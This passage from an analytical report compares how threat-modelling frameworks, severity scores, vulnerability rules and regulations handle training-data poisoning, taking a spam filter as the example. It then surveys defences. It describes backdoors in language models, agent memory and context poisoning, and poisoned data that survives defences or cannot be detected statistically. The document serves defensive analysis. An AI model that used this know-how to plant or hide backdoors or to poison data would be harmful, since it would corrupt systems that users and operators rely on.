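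MITRE ATLAS's definition of poisoning has become much broader, whereas Microsoft's definition of tampering narrowed between 1999 and 2005. MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, has a copy of an earlier version of the ATLAS entry, titled *Poison Training Data*. In that version, attackers poison a dataset "by modifying the underlying data or its labels" to plant a weakness that a trigger activates later. The current entry, *Training Data Poisoning* (MITRE ATLAS, 2026), last revised on 31 July, covers adding, removing or modifying examples, altering labels, and manipulating feedback and data collection. It also covers targeted errors and generally worse performance, as well as backdoors.

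The analyst can record the spammer's manipulation of feedback as "Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020)", whether or not the accounts were authorised. A second entry, Establish Accounts, covers the 40 new accounts. The Valid Accounts entry doesn't apply because it concerns stolen credentials, which this spammer didn't need.

The revised entry leaves it unclear how to classify an attack made through a public report button. Its last paragraph lists two routes for poisoned data, access to the training pipeline and the supply chain. A report button fits neither unless "access" includes the right to send a report. An analyst could also file the attack under a different entry, Poison AI Model, which includes training a model on poisoned data among its methods.

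How real the threat of poisoning appears in MITRE ATLAS depends on which entry a reader consults. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of maturity. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. ATLAS rates Training Data Poisoning as realized but Poison AI Model as only demonstrated.

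A single level for all training-data poisoning also hides large differences. One of ATLAS's real cases concerns VirusTotal, the malware-scanning service. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the case, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time, and comparing the text inside them showed that they were all equivalent. This closely resembles a burst of false reports to a mail filter. It is much weaker evidence that anyone has planted a lasting backdoor in a language model's pretraining text, though ATLAS puts both attacks under the same "realized" entry.

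The poisoning entry covers late effects, noting that the behaviour may persist in the model after the poisoned data are no longer accessible. Without this note, the mail company might delete the false reports and consider the problem solved while the old filter was still running. The description of the Impact tactic covers silent effects, warning that business processes "can look fine" although an attacker has altered them. An analyst who reads only about the technique will miss this warning. The poisoning entry used to warn that the planted weakness might not be easy to detect, but the revised version does not.

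SPARTA, a catalogue for space systems, contains an entry closer to the spammer's attack. MITRE D3FEND reproduces it as *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*. An attacker poisons the training data of a security monitor so that it treats hostile behaviour as normal. The operators install the new model as a routine update, and the monitor later overlooks the attacker. Most of this description also fits the attack on the mail company's spam filter. A related entry, in MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, describes the poisoned model as behaving incorrectly "while appearing valid".

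These catalogues describe what attackers do, but none contains a diagram of the company's own system. The analyst still has to work out that data from the report button ends up in the training set.

### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists ten main risks for applications that use large language models. The fourth, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, covers manipulated data for pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding (converting text into lists of numbers that a program can search).

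OWASP's category is wider than training-data poisoning. It also covers attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up embedded documents in a database before it answers. A false document in the database can mislead the model without changing its parameters. ATLAS lists this separately as RAG Poisoning. Deleting the false document stops the model from retrieving it again, but a model already trained on a false example stays the same when that example is deleted from the training data.

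OWASP calls data poisoning an integrity attack because tampering with the training data impairs the model's ability to make accurate predictions. This joins the two meanings of integrity, since changing the data makes the outputs worse. It leaves open what to call a false report that changed no existing data, but one of OWASP's scenarios is broad enough to include this case. In that scenario, a malicious actor or competitor creates falsified documents for training, and the model's outputs reflect them.

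The entry discusses silence and delay together only for backdoors, which testers may miss if they don't have the trigger. The spammer's attack could stay hidden simply because the weekly test contains few or none of this sender's messages. The mail filter is also not a language model, so its analyst might not open the list at all.

### Entries for AI agents

Unlike a mail filter, an AI agent may save notes from one conversation to read in the next, and it may call outside tools, such as programs that search a database or send a message. ATLAS has added entries for both. In October 2025 it added AI Agent Context Poisoning, where the context is the text an agent works from, with subdivisions for the agent's memory and for a single conversation thread. In 2026 it added entries on poisoned tools, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, code or responses.

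Suppose the company replaced its filter with an agent that reads each message and keeps notes on senders. The spammer might then get the agent to save a note that this sender is trustworthy. As before, fake invoices would reach the inbox six weeks later, but no training would have taken place. The analyst would record context poisoning of the memory instead of training-data poisoning. If the company also used the agent's past decisions as training examples, the false note could produce false labels, and the analyst would record both.

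Plain STRIDE handles the saved note better than the trained filter, because the notes are an ordinary data store that people can read and delete false entries from. The problem of authority remains, though, because the agent wrote the note itself and had permission to do so. In the terms of STRIDE's original memo, the spammer caused a trusted entity to modify data improperly.

### What each method leads the analyst to record

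| Method | Likely entry for the spammer's attack | Prompt about silent errors | Prompt about late effects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain STRIDE | Tampering with the reports or the training set | None | None | False reports from valid users, unless the analyst already knows of them |
| STRIDE-AI | Tampering with labelled data, and spoofing | Held-out test cases | A general maintenance stage | False reports, if the analyst relies on the threat tree |
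| Microsoft's questions | A list of gaps in validation, detection and tracing | A direct question | Questions on tracing and on earlier models | A standard for a good enough answer |
| MITRE ATLAS | Training Data Poisoning and Establish Accounts | A remark under the Impact tactic | A remark that the behaviour may persist | The place in the company's system where the attack enters |
| OWASP | Data and model poisoning, an integrity attack | For backdoors | For backdoors | Models other than language models |

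Microsoft's questions give the mail company the most useful record because they lead to specific faults it can fix before an attack, such as the 30-day limit on its logs. ATLAS gives the attack the clearest name, which would help the company compare its case with others. Plain STRIDE is most likely to produce an entry that looks finished but misses the attack.

None of the methods prompts the analyst to record how many days the company would need to notice the error or how many days it keeps the evidence. Both numbers matter in this case, and a team could easily add them to Microsoft's questions.

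### One vocabulary or two

Jaal and Bahsi argue for using a single familiar method to model both conventional threats and threats to machine learning. Because threat modelling brings together system owners, architects and security analysts, they argue that a method everyone involved understands may achieve more than a sophisticated one. They also point out that attacks on machine learning often depend on conventional ones. For example, someone who wants to copy a model by sending it many queries may first have to get around a query limit. An analyst who uses a separate method for each kind of attack could miss how the two steps connect. Marshall and colleagues likewise warn that neglecting traditional threats makes attacks on machine learning easier.

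MITRE argues for a separate catalogue. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) call traditional models essential but say they do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. A project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, has helped to produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so it can add new attacks quickly, whereas STRIDE has kept the same six categories since 1999. Cunningham and Dotter are describing their own organisation's product, but ATLAS's revised poisoning entry supports their argument because it explicitly includes the manipulation of feedback, which STRIDE's definition of tampering does not.

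Cheah (2026), a member of a working group at the professional association ISACA, gives a different reason in the opinion piece *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*. STRIDE assumes that software is deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same result. Generative models are probabilistic, and they receive instructions and data in the same natural language, so he concludes that security teams need new frameworks. His argument is strong for chatbots that an attacker can manipulate with prompts, but weaker for poisoning, because a trained mail filter is deterministic and plain STRIDE still does not cover the spammer's attack. Cheah also thinks that a taxonomy alone is not enough.

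Researchers could settle part of this dispute by giving several teams the same system, with a known set of weaknesses, and counting how many each team finds with each method. In the healthcare study, Jaal and Bahsi found 18 threats to the machine-learning part of their system, 8 specific to machine learning and 10 conventional. Four experts, whom they recruited from their own professional networks, agreed that the threats were relevant. But the researchers acknowledge that they had no complete list to compare against, so nobody can say whether the 8 were most of the threats or only a few. A high count also proves little in itself, since many of the 96 threats that Microsoft's tool proposed for Husky AI were repetitive.

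The study also shows that the two sides are closer than they seem. Jaal and Bahsi kept STRIDE's diagram and categories but took their knowledge of attacks on machine learning partly from NIST's taxonomy and Microsoft's 2019 guidance, so their result is not evidence that the six categories alone would have led them to poisoning. ATLAS links many of its entries to ATT&CK. Establish Accounts is linked because attackers open false accounts against all kinds of systems. Training Data Poisoning has no ATT&CK link, so an analyst who knew only ATT&CK could record how the spammer got the 40 accounts but would have no matching entry for how the reports affected the filter.

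## Rating and reporting an attack that shows no error

After naming a threat, an engineer has to decide how urgent it is. Microsoft's engineers use a bug bar, a table that gives each kind of flaw a severity and so determines which ones they fix first. If an attack later succeeds, somebody has to recognise it as an incident and perhaps report it. Rating a threat and recognising and reporting an attack are all easier when something visibly breaks.

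### Microsoft's comparisons and ratings

In their 2019 guidance, Marshall and colleagues gave most attacks a severity rating and a conventional counterpart. The table shows their entries for poisoning and, for comparison, two for perturbing a finished model's input.

| Attack | Conventional counterpart | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | A trojaned host, through which the attacker stays on the network | Critical |
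| Indiscriminate poisoning | Denial of service by an authenticated user against a high-value asset | Important |
| Perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Perturbation that produces any wrong answer | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |

Marshall and colleagues rate targeted poisoning Critical, above indiscriminate poisoning. Targeted poisoning is usually harder to notice, but that may not explain its higher rating, because they raise the difficulty of noticing an attack under indiscriminate poisoning. Many datasets are public and unvetted, they write, so a company may struggle to spot the damage at all. Their example is a company that trains on oil futures data from a trusted website, which an attacker then breaks into.

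The ratings depend more on how much the attacker controls the result. Perturbation attacks involve no training data but are split the same way. They are rated critical if the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives, and important if the attacker can only cause some wrong answer. Similarly, a trojaned host gives an intruder control, whereas denial of service only deprives others of the service.

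Attacks that give the attacker control over the model's output are often hard to notice, because an attacker who wants a particular result needs the victim to keep using the model. The ratings therefore tend to rank the less noticeable attack higher, but because of the control it gives, not because it is hard to notice. Weak indiscriminate poisoning is an exception. If an attack lowers the mail filter's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, the weekly test will probably miss it, but it gets the same rating as an attack that makes the filter useless.

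The comparison with denial of service also understates how long indiscriminate poisoning can last. A company can often stop an authenticated user from overloading a server by blocking the account, but blocking the account does not remove poisoned records already in the training set.

The bug bar supplement by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) covers only malicious behaviour that would result in a security incident or a fix. Like the NIST taxonomy, it therefore leaves out careless spam reports.

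Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a different test, under which data poisoning counts as a vulnerability only if it has a demonstrable effect on the final model that would be absent without the poisoning. For a backdoor, someone has to show that it persists in the final model and that particular inputs can trigger it.

This test suits a researcher who planted the backdoor and knows the trigger. A victim such as the mail company would find the test much harder to meet, because it may no longer have the data or know which records to leave out.

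By November 2024, Microsoft rated data poisoning critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or generates content shown directly to them, and low if only the attacker is affected. It no longer distinguished targeted from indiscriminate poisoning. Both attacks on the mail filter would be critical because the filter sorts everybody's mail, although Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation.

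Microsoft, which created STRIDE, assesses direct changes to a finished model's parameters under its existing category of tampering, but now puts data poisoning in a new category called model manipulation. Its description of the new category still uses the phrase "tampering with" for what a poisoner does to the training data.

### Scoring how hard a failure is to detect

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which a later version of STRIDE-AI borrows from safety engineering, includes detection in the rating. Military engineers used the technique first, and it spread to aerospace, nuclear electronics and car manufacturing. A team lists the ways in which each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In the common version, the team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be, occurrence (O) is how often the cause is likely to arise,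 and detection (D) is how likely the existing checks are to miss it. A high detection score therefore means that the failure is hard to catch. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

S × O × D

Suppose the mail company compares two attacks. In the first, spam full of ordinary words makes the filter block most mail. In the second, false reports make the filter block one important supplier. The company gives both a severity of 8, because either could lose it a major customer, and an occurrence of 3, because it expects few attempts. The weekly test would almost certainly catch the first attack's effects before release, so that attack gets a detection score of 2. The second adds only 9 or 10 errors to the usual 500, so its detection score is 9.

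Loud failure: 8 × 3 × 2 = 48

Silent failure: 8 × 3 × 9 = 216

The silent failure scores four and a half times as high, but that does not mean it carries four and a half times the risk. The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so it is unclear what a product of such numbers represents.

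The choice of numbers can even decide which failure ranks first. Suppose a frequent fault that delays mail scores 5 × 9 × 5 = 225, just above the silent attack's 216. The person who wrote the occurrence scale could have numbered the step for "few attempts" 4 instead of 3, and placed the steps above it closer together. The silent attack would then score 8 × 4 × 9 = 288 and rank above the delays, although neither failure had changed. Very different failures can also get the same score. A trivial fault with a severity of 3 and an occurrence of 8 also scores 216 if it is as hard to detect as the silent attack.

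Defenders of the method reply that the number only helps a team decide what to discuss first. That is fair as long as nobody uses a fixed cut-off, such as ignoring everything below 100. A better answer for the two attacks on the mail filter is that they differ only in their detection score, so any rule that ranks harder-to-detect failures higher puts the silent attack first. For example, adding the scores instead of multiplying them gives 20 for the silent attack and 13 for the other. This answer does not apply to the delayed mail, where all three scores differ. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the product of the scores with a table that assigns a priority to each combination of scores and gives most weight to severity.

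For poisoning, choosing the scores is a bigger problem than multiplying them. A manufacturer can estimate occurrence from records of how often a part has broken. Few companies have records of poisoning, and those records leave out attacks that nobody noticed. An attack that is hard to notice therefore gets a higher detection score, but its occurrence score can be too low, and the two effects offset each other when the scores are multiplied.

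Severity is also hard to separate from detection, because silent harm accumulates. In the earlier example of a filter that handles a million messages a week, blocking the supplier caused 950 extra errors a week, or 11,400 over twelve weeks. The loud failure causes no extra errors if the test catches it before release. The company could raise the silent failure's severity score to reflect this difference, but it would then count the difficulty of detection in both scores. A detection score of 9 means that the existing checks would probably miss the failure, but it doesn't indicate whether someone would discover it a week or a year later.

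### What the common vulnerability score leaves out

Security teams more often encounter the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. It rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can exploit it and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score does not cover detection.

Version 3.1 makes this easy to check because its formula is short. Suppose an attacker can send false reports over the internet, with little difficulty, from an ordinary account, without anyone else having to do anything. The standard assigns a number to each of these conditions and multiplies them:

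8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

If the attack has a high impact on one of the three properties and none on the others, the impact is

6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The sum is about 6.43, which the standard rounds up to 6.5, a medium severity. The calculation is the same for integrity and availability. An attack that silently blocks a supplier (integrity, in NIST's terms) and one that visibly ruins the filter (availability) therefore both score 6.5 if the analyst rates each impact high. Their FMEA scores were 216 and 48, respectively.

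Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced this formula and added optional entries, such as how easily a system recovers. It has no entry for whether the defender would notice the attack. This omission is reasonable because CVSS describes a known flaw in a product, while the chance of noticing an attack depends on how each customer monitors that product. But a company that ranks its own threats by CVSS alone won't rank an attack higher for being hard to notice.

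### Vulnerability identifiers for poisoned models

A disclosed software flaw often receives a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, so that users can check whether they have the affected version. The supplier often assigns the number itself. A poisoned model that many organisations have downloaded seems to need the same treatment.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit, with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. They forbid assigners from deciding a case solely by the type of technology, such as machine learning. A revised edition, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August (CVE Program, 2026).

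Under the 2024 rules, the mail company's filter should not receive a number, however much damage the poisoning does, because the filter has never been publicly available. If the company sold it, the answer would depend on which kind of error the attacker caused. The rules generally exclude ways of getting past a detector, unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. So a filter trained by an attacker to let spam through might not qualify, but this exclusion would not apply to one trained to block a supplier.

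A published model with a backdoor has a stronger case for being treated as vulnerable. Under the rules, assigners may, but need not, treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious. Examples in the rules are trojan horses, backdoors and similar supply chain compromises.

A poisoned dataset is harder to place because its records do nothing until somebody trains on them. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the weakness lay in the combination of poisoned and clean examples. The rules for shared flaws also fit poorly. Products that share vulnerable code get one number, while those that don't should get separate numbers. Ten models trained on the same poisoned dataset share data rather than code, so they could get ten numbers. Under the 2024 rules, assigners should explain how numbers are related where this is useful, which would at least let a reader connect the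 ten.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, opposes assigning CVE numbers to models in most cases. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number should identify a discrete weakness that somebody can fix. Any model is open to certain attacks if users can query it without limit, so a CVE number for one model would only describe a weakness that all models share. The article compares this to an attacker extracting data from a database through a badly written website, where the database works as designed and the flaw is in the website.

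NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberate training-data poisoning. If the poisoning has put a reproducible backdoor into a specific parameter file, users can identify that file and stop using it. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers supply chain measures, such as checking where data came from.

The exception is sensible, but it covers only part of the problem. Only someone who knows the trigger can reproduce a backdoor. A number attached to one file also doesn't automatically identify the models that others have fine-tuned from it. Those models are different files, yet Hu et al. and Syros et al. found that the backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

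*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) takes the opposite position and calls for a separate global database of AI vulnerabilities. It argues that CVE and the related catalogues suit static flaws in code but lack support for systems whose behaviour depends on data. A CVE Program working group has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive CVE numbers. According to CVE Board minutes, the playbook concentrates on prompt injection and on bugs in the programs that load models, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. That may be true of the problems people report, but silent poisoning is unlikely to be well represented among them.

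### When poisoning becomes an incident

Security teams usually start an investigation with something they can observe, such as an alarm or a run of failed logins. The mail company has only a supplier's phone call. Its logs have expired, so it has no recorded event to link to the incident.

The working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, does not require a visible error. It covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of connected systems or of the information on them. The definition comes from a playbook by a US government-led cybersecurity partnership, and data poisoning is among the examples. By this definition, the supplier's case was an incident weeks before anybody noticed it. The word "imminently"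 may also cover a backdoor that has not yet been triggered.

However, the occurrence must be "without lawful authority", so false reports from valid accounts are again difficult to classify. Raunak and Cihon list data poisoning without distinguishing break-ins from ordinary use, so they probably meant to include both.

Raunak and Cihon propose a second category, AI-induced incidents, for harm from misuse or malfunction that does not compromise the system's security. They plan to update response practices for attacks on AI and to develop separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. In week 12, the mail company may be unable to choose between the two categories because it doesn't know whether the reports were malicious. Preserving the remaining evidence as if there had been an attack would be safer, because the company can correct the category later but cannot recover deleted records.

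At the same workshop, the NIST computer scientist Alex Nelson discussed possible changes to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current edition of NIST's response guide. In his talk, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), he asked which example incidents would justify new guidance. The question is practical, but known incidents are a biased sample because they include poisoning that visibly breaks a chatbot and leave out poisoning that nobody has traced.

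NIST published IR 8621, its report on the workshop, in November 2026. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere had taken part. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists areas for future work that include monitoring and evidence collection, sharing information about incidents, and clearer responsibilities for those who develop, deploy and use a model. NIST also plans to update the response guide and explore new resources to help model developers prepare.

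Work on monitoring and evidence therefore remains to be done. A March report from NIST (2026), based on three workshops and a literature review, had also recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. Responsibility matters as much as technique. If the mail company's subsidiary adapts the filter, the subsidiary sees the wrong verdicts but the parent company holds the training data, so neither can investigate properly without the other.

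### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their technical protections must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. Whether "unauthorised third parties" covers users with valid accounts could be disputed, and the phrase doesn't obviously include a dishonest employee.

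These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as toys. An ordinary mail filter is in neither group.

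The Act defines a serious incident by its harm. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A backdoor that has not yet been triggered has caused no such harm, so it is not a serious incident under the Act, but it may be an incident under the definition Raunak and Cihon use.

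The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The provider normally has at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, or 10 if somebody has died. Silent poisoning can delay the report even when the harm is obvious. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a hospital's triage model so that it underrates the urgency of one group of patients, and a patient in that group dies after a long wait. The staff know about the death at once, but they may attribute it to the illness or to a crowded ward, and then nobody tells the model's provider.

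## Which controls each classification leads to

An engineer who classifies poisoning as tampering can use standard security defences, such as hashes, signatures, access rules and backups, to protect a training set against unauthorised changes. NIST's taxonomy classifies poisoning by its effect on the model, which leads an engineer to examine what the records contain and how the filter behaves. The mail company needs both kinds of control, because a user with a valid account can poison the filter through the report button despite hashes and access rules, and testing the filter won't keep an intruder out of the archive.

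### Integrity controls

*AI Data Security* (2025) explains how to apply the conventional defences to training data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and one agency each from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to hash their datasets, sign the original version, and have anyone who revises it sign the revision. It also recommends stricter access rules for more sensitive data.

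The agencies also recommend recording the data's provenance in an append-only ledger, a list to which programs can add entries but from which nobody can remove any. A common way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash when computing the next:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If an intruder rewrites entry 500, its hash and every later hash change. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can tell that the log was altered. At the mail company, one entry would record which account reported a message and when, and later entries would record what the company's programs did with the report.

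| Control | What a successful check shows | Poisoned data that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has not changed since somebody computed the hash | Anything already in the file at that time |
| Signature | The holder of a key signed this version | False labels that the signer overlooked or added |
| Access rule | The account had permission to write | False reports from permitted accounts |
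| Provenance record | Where a record came from and what happened to it | A false record with an accurate history |

A correctly signed dataset can therefore still be poisoned. When the spammer sent 1,000 false reports from 40 accounts, every control worked, but the filter still learned to treat the spammer's messages as legitimate. The accounts had permission to report, the ledger recorded each report correctly, and an employee signed the finished training set, which still matched its hash on the day of training.

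The NSA and its partners acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed details about who made or edited a picture or other media, do not by themselves show whether the content is true. The agencies also suggest that buyers require suppliers to certify their datasets, but such a certificate can rule out only known compromised data.

Provenance records are still the most useful of these controls against false reports, because they help after the attack. Once the company suspects one account, it can find all of that account's reports, look for similar accounts, and list the filter versions trained on their reports. To do this, it has to keep the records for at least as long as it trains on the reports.

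The agencies advise checking the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database. This could keep the filter from being trained on an intruder's edit. A program that permanently crops or resizes an image should save the result as a new entry and document the change. That takes more storage, and the agencies accept that organisations may have to delete old material.

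The agencies want curators of datasets that consist of web addresses to publish a hash of every item, and users to discard downloads that don't match, even though many mismatches are harmless. They suggest countering edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot by copying the articles in random order, or by freezing edits until reviewers have examined them. An attacker would then have to keep a malicious edit in place for longer. Both measures depend on editors recognising the malicious edit, and the agencies warn that a subtle one may look valid to editors.

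Hashing cannot verify crawled pages because there is no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies suggest checking for agreement between websites instead, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. This makes an attack harder for someone with one site, but the Pravda network, with more than 190 sites, could create that agreement on its own. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check crawled data not to use them until some trust infrastructure exists. The mail company could follow this advice by dropping its public collection, but most developers of large language models depend on crawled text.

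### Filtering the records

Outlier filtering describes each record with numbers, such as its length or how often each word occurs, and removes the records furthest from the typical ones. It would easily catch the messages that ruined SpamBayes, which were each roughly 300 times as long as an average message.

A false spam report about an invoice is harder to catch because the message is ordinary and only the label is wrong. A program can look for false labels by comparing each message's label with those of similar messages. If one of a supplier's 100 invoices is labelled spam, the program can flag it because the other 99 are labelled legitimate. But if an attacker reports 1,000 similar invoices as spam, the false labels outnumber the true ones, and the program may change the true labels to spam.

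Other filters group records by how a trained model represents them internally. Vassilev and colleagues report that this has worked for image classifiers but not against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. They note that filtering works better when poison makes up a large share of the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned fine-tuning data that survived 11 data-level defences, including some designed with full knowledge of the attack. They recommend adding provenance records and audits of the finished model, although the audits they tried only sometimes detected the attack.

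The NSA and its partners call filtering at web scale a best-effort activity and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. The evidence that this works is mixed. In one of Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, so adding clean data should weaken it. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data helped create the backdoor. The mail company therefore can't assume that adding clean mail will make its filter safer.

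### Testing a batch before accepting it

The company can measure a record's effect on the filter instead of inspecting the record. Nelson and colleagues proposed this method for SpamBayes and called it reject on negative impact (RONI). The company trains one filter with the record and one without it, tests both on the same messages, and rejects the record if it lowers accuracy.

Testing every record separately would take about 100,000 extra training runs a week, and any one of the 1,000 false reports would have almost no effect on its own. Testing whole batches is more practical, but the company has to group the reports well. If it groups them by account, each of the spammer's 40 batches contains only 25 false reports on average. If it groups them by the week the accounts were opened, all 1,000 may fall into one batch.

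The choice of test messages matters just as much. The false reports about the supplier barely changed overall accuracy, so the company would need to test on that supplier's mail to detect them. RONI can also fail when poison takes effect only once similar clean mail arrives, because it may then reject the clean mail and leave the poison in the training set.

### Tests on chosen subgroups

Testing each important sender separately reveals errors that an average hides, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose a weekly test contains ten messages from each of 500 suppliers, and an unpoisoned filter misclassifies 5% of messages at random. Each supplier has about a 1.2% chance of three or more errors, so a threshold of three would produce about six false alarms a week. With a threshold of four, the chance falls to about 0.1%, which means about one false alarm every two weeks. If an attack blocked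 half of one supplier's mail, the test would still detect it 83% of the time.

Real errors are less random than this, so the company should set the threshold using its own past results. Someone who does not label the training data should label the test messages. Otherwise, a dishonest employee could corrupt both.

An attacker may also choose a group that the company didn't think to test. Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result for attacks on whole subgroups.

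Monitoring after release requires similar care. The NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes in performance are more likely to be drift, and that sudden, large ones are more likely to be an attack. The attack on the supplier would go unnoticed under this rule because it barely changes overall performance, while an innocent redesign of many suppliers' invoices could look like an attack. Attackers can also poison data gradually, as Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006.

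### Tracing a wrong verdict to its source

Once the company knows of a wrong verdict, it can try to find the records responsible. The direct way to measure the effect of record z on an invoice is to retrain without it and compare the losses:

effect of z = L(invoice, trained with z) − L(invoice, trained without z)

Here L is calculated with the invoice's correct label, so a positive result means the record increased the error. Influence functions, a statistical method, estimate which records most affected a prediction, without retraining the model for each one.

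If 1,000 similar reports caused the error, removing one leaves 999 in place, so each may seem unimportant. Removing all the reports from one source avoids this problem but gives a less precise answer. Vassilev and colleagues also mention poison forensics, a technique for finding the root cause of a poisoning attack.

Tracing needs the training data and a known wrong output, so it can't find a dormant backdoor. It also can't distinguish an attacker from a careless user whose reports had the same effect.

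### Scanning a finished model

An organisation that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. In 2019, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, announced a programme to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that two main methods emerged.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but in large models the anomalies become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. Methods that worked on images often failed on language.

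Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract concept. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce memorised training data, then ranking pieces of that text by how the model responds to them. A poisoned model tends to attend to its trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the trigger makes its answers much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

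*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner that works this way detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These results are for backdoors with a fixed output, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft found that varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code, were harder to handle. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

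A scan can show an investigator where to look next even if it doesn't find the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, although none of the prompts it found activated the backdoor.

Scanners can also flag models that nobody has poisoned. Reese and colleagues found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models learn from misleading patterns in clean data, such as cows always standing on grass. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that defenders can't distinguish backdoors from naturally occurring features without further assumptions about the attack. A positive scan is therefore a reason to repair the model but doesn't prove that anyone attacked it.

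Whether an attacker can make a backdoor impossible to reconstruct depends on what the attacker controls. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot do this if the model learns the rule for recognising triggers only from the labels of its training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The proof assumes that the defender already has enough inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which may be very hard to find.

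An attacker who controls the whole training process can do more. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed that, for a large class of networks, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that are statistically undetectable even to someone who has all the parameters. This matters to a customer who buys a trained model, but does not affect the mail company, which trains its own filter.

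### Partition-and-vote training

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each record determines its part, so adding or removing a record doesn't move any others to a different part.

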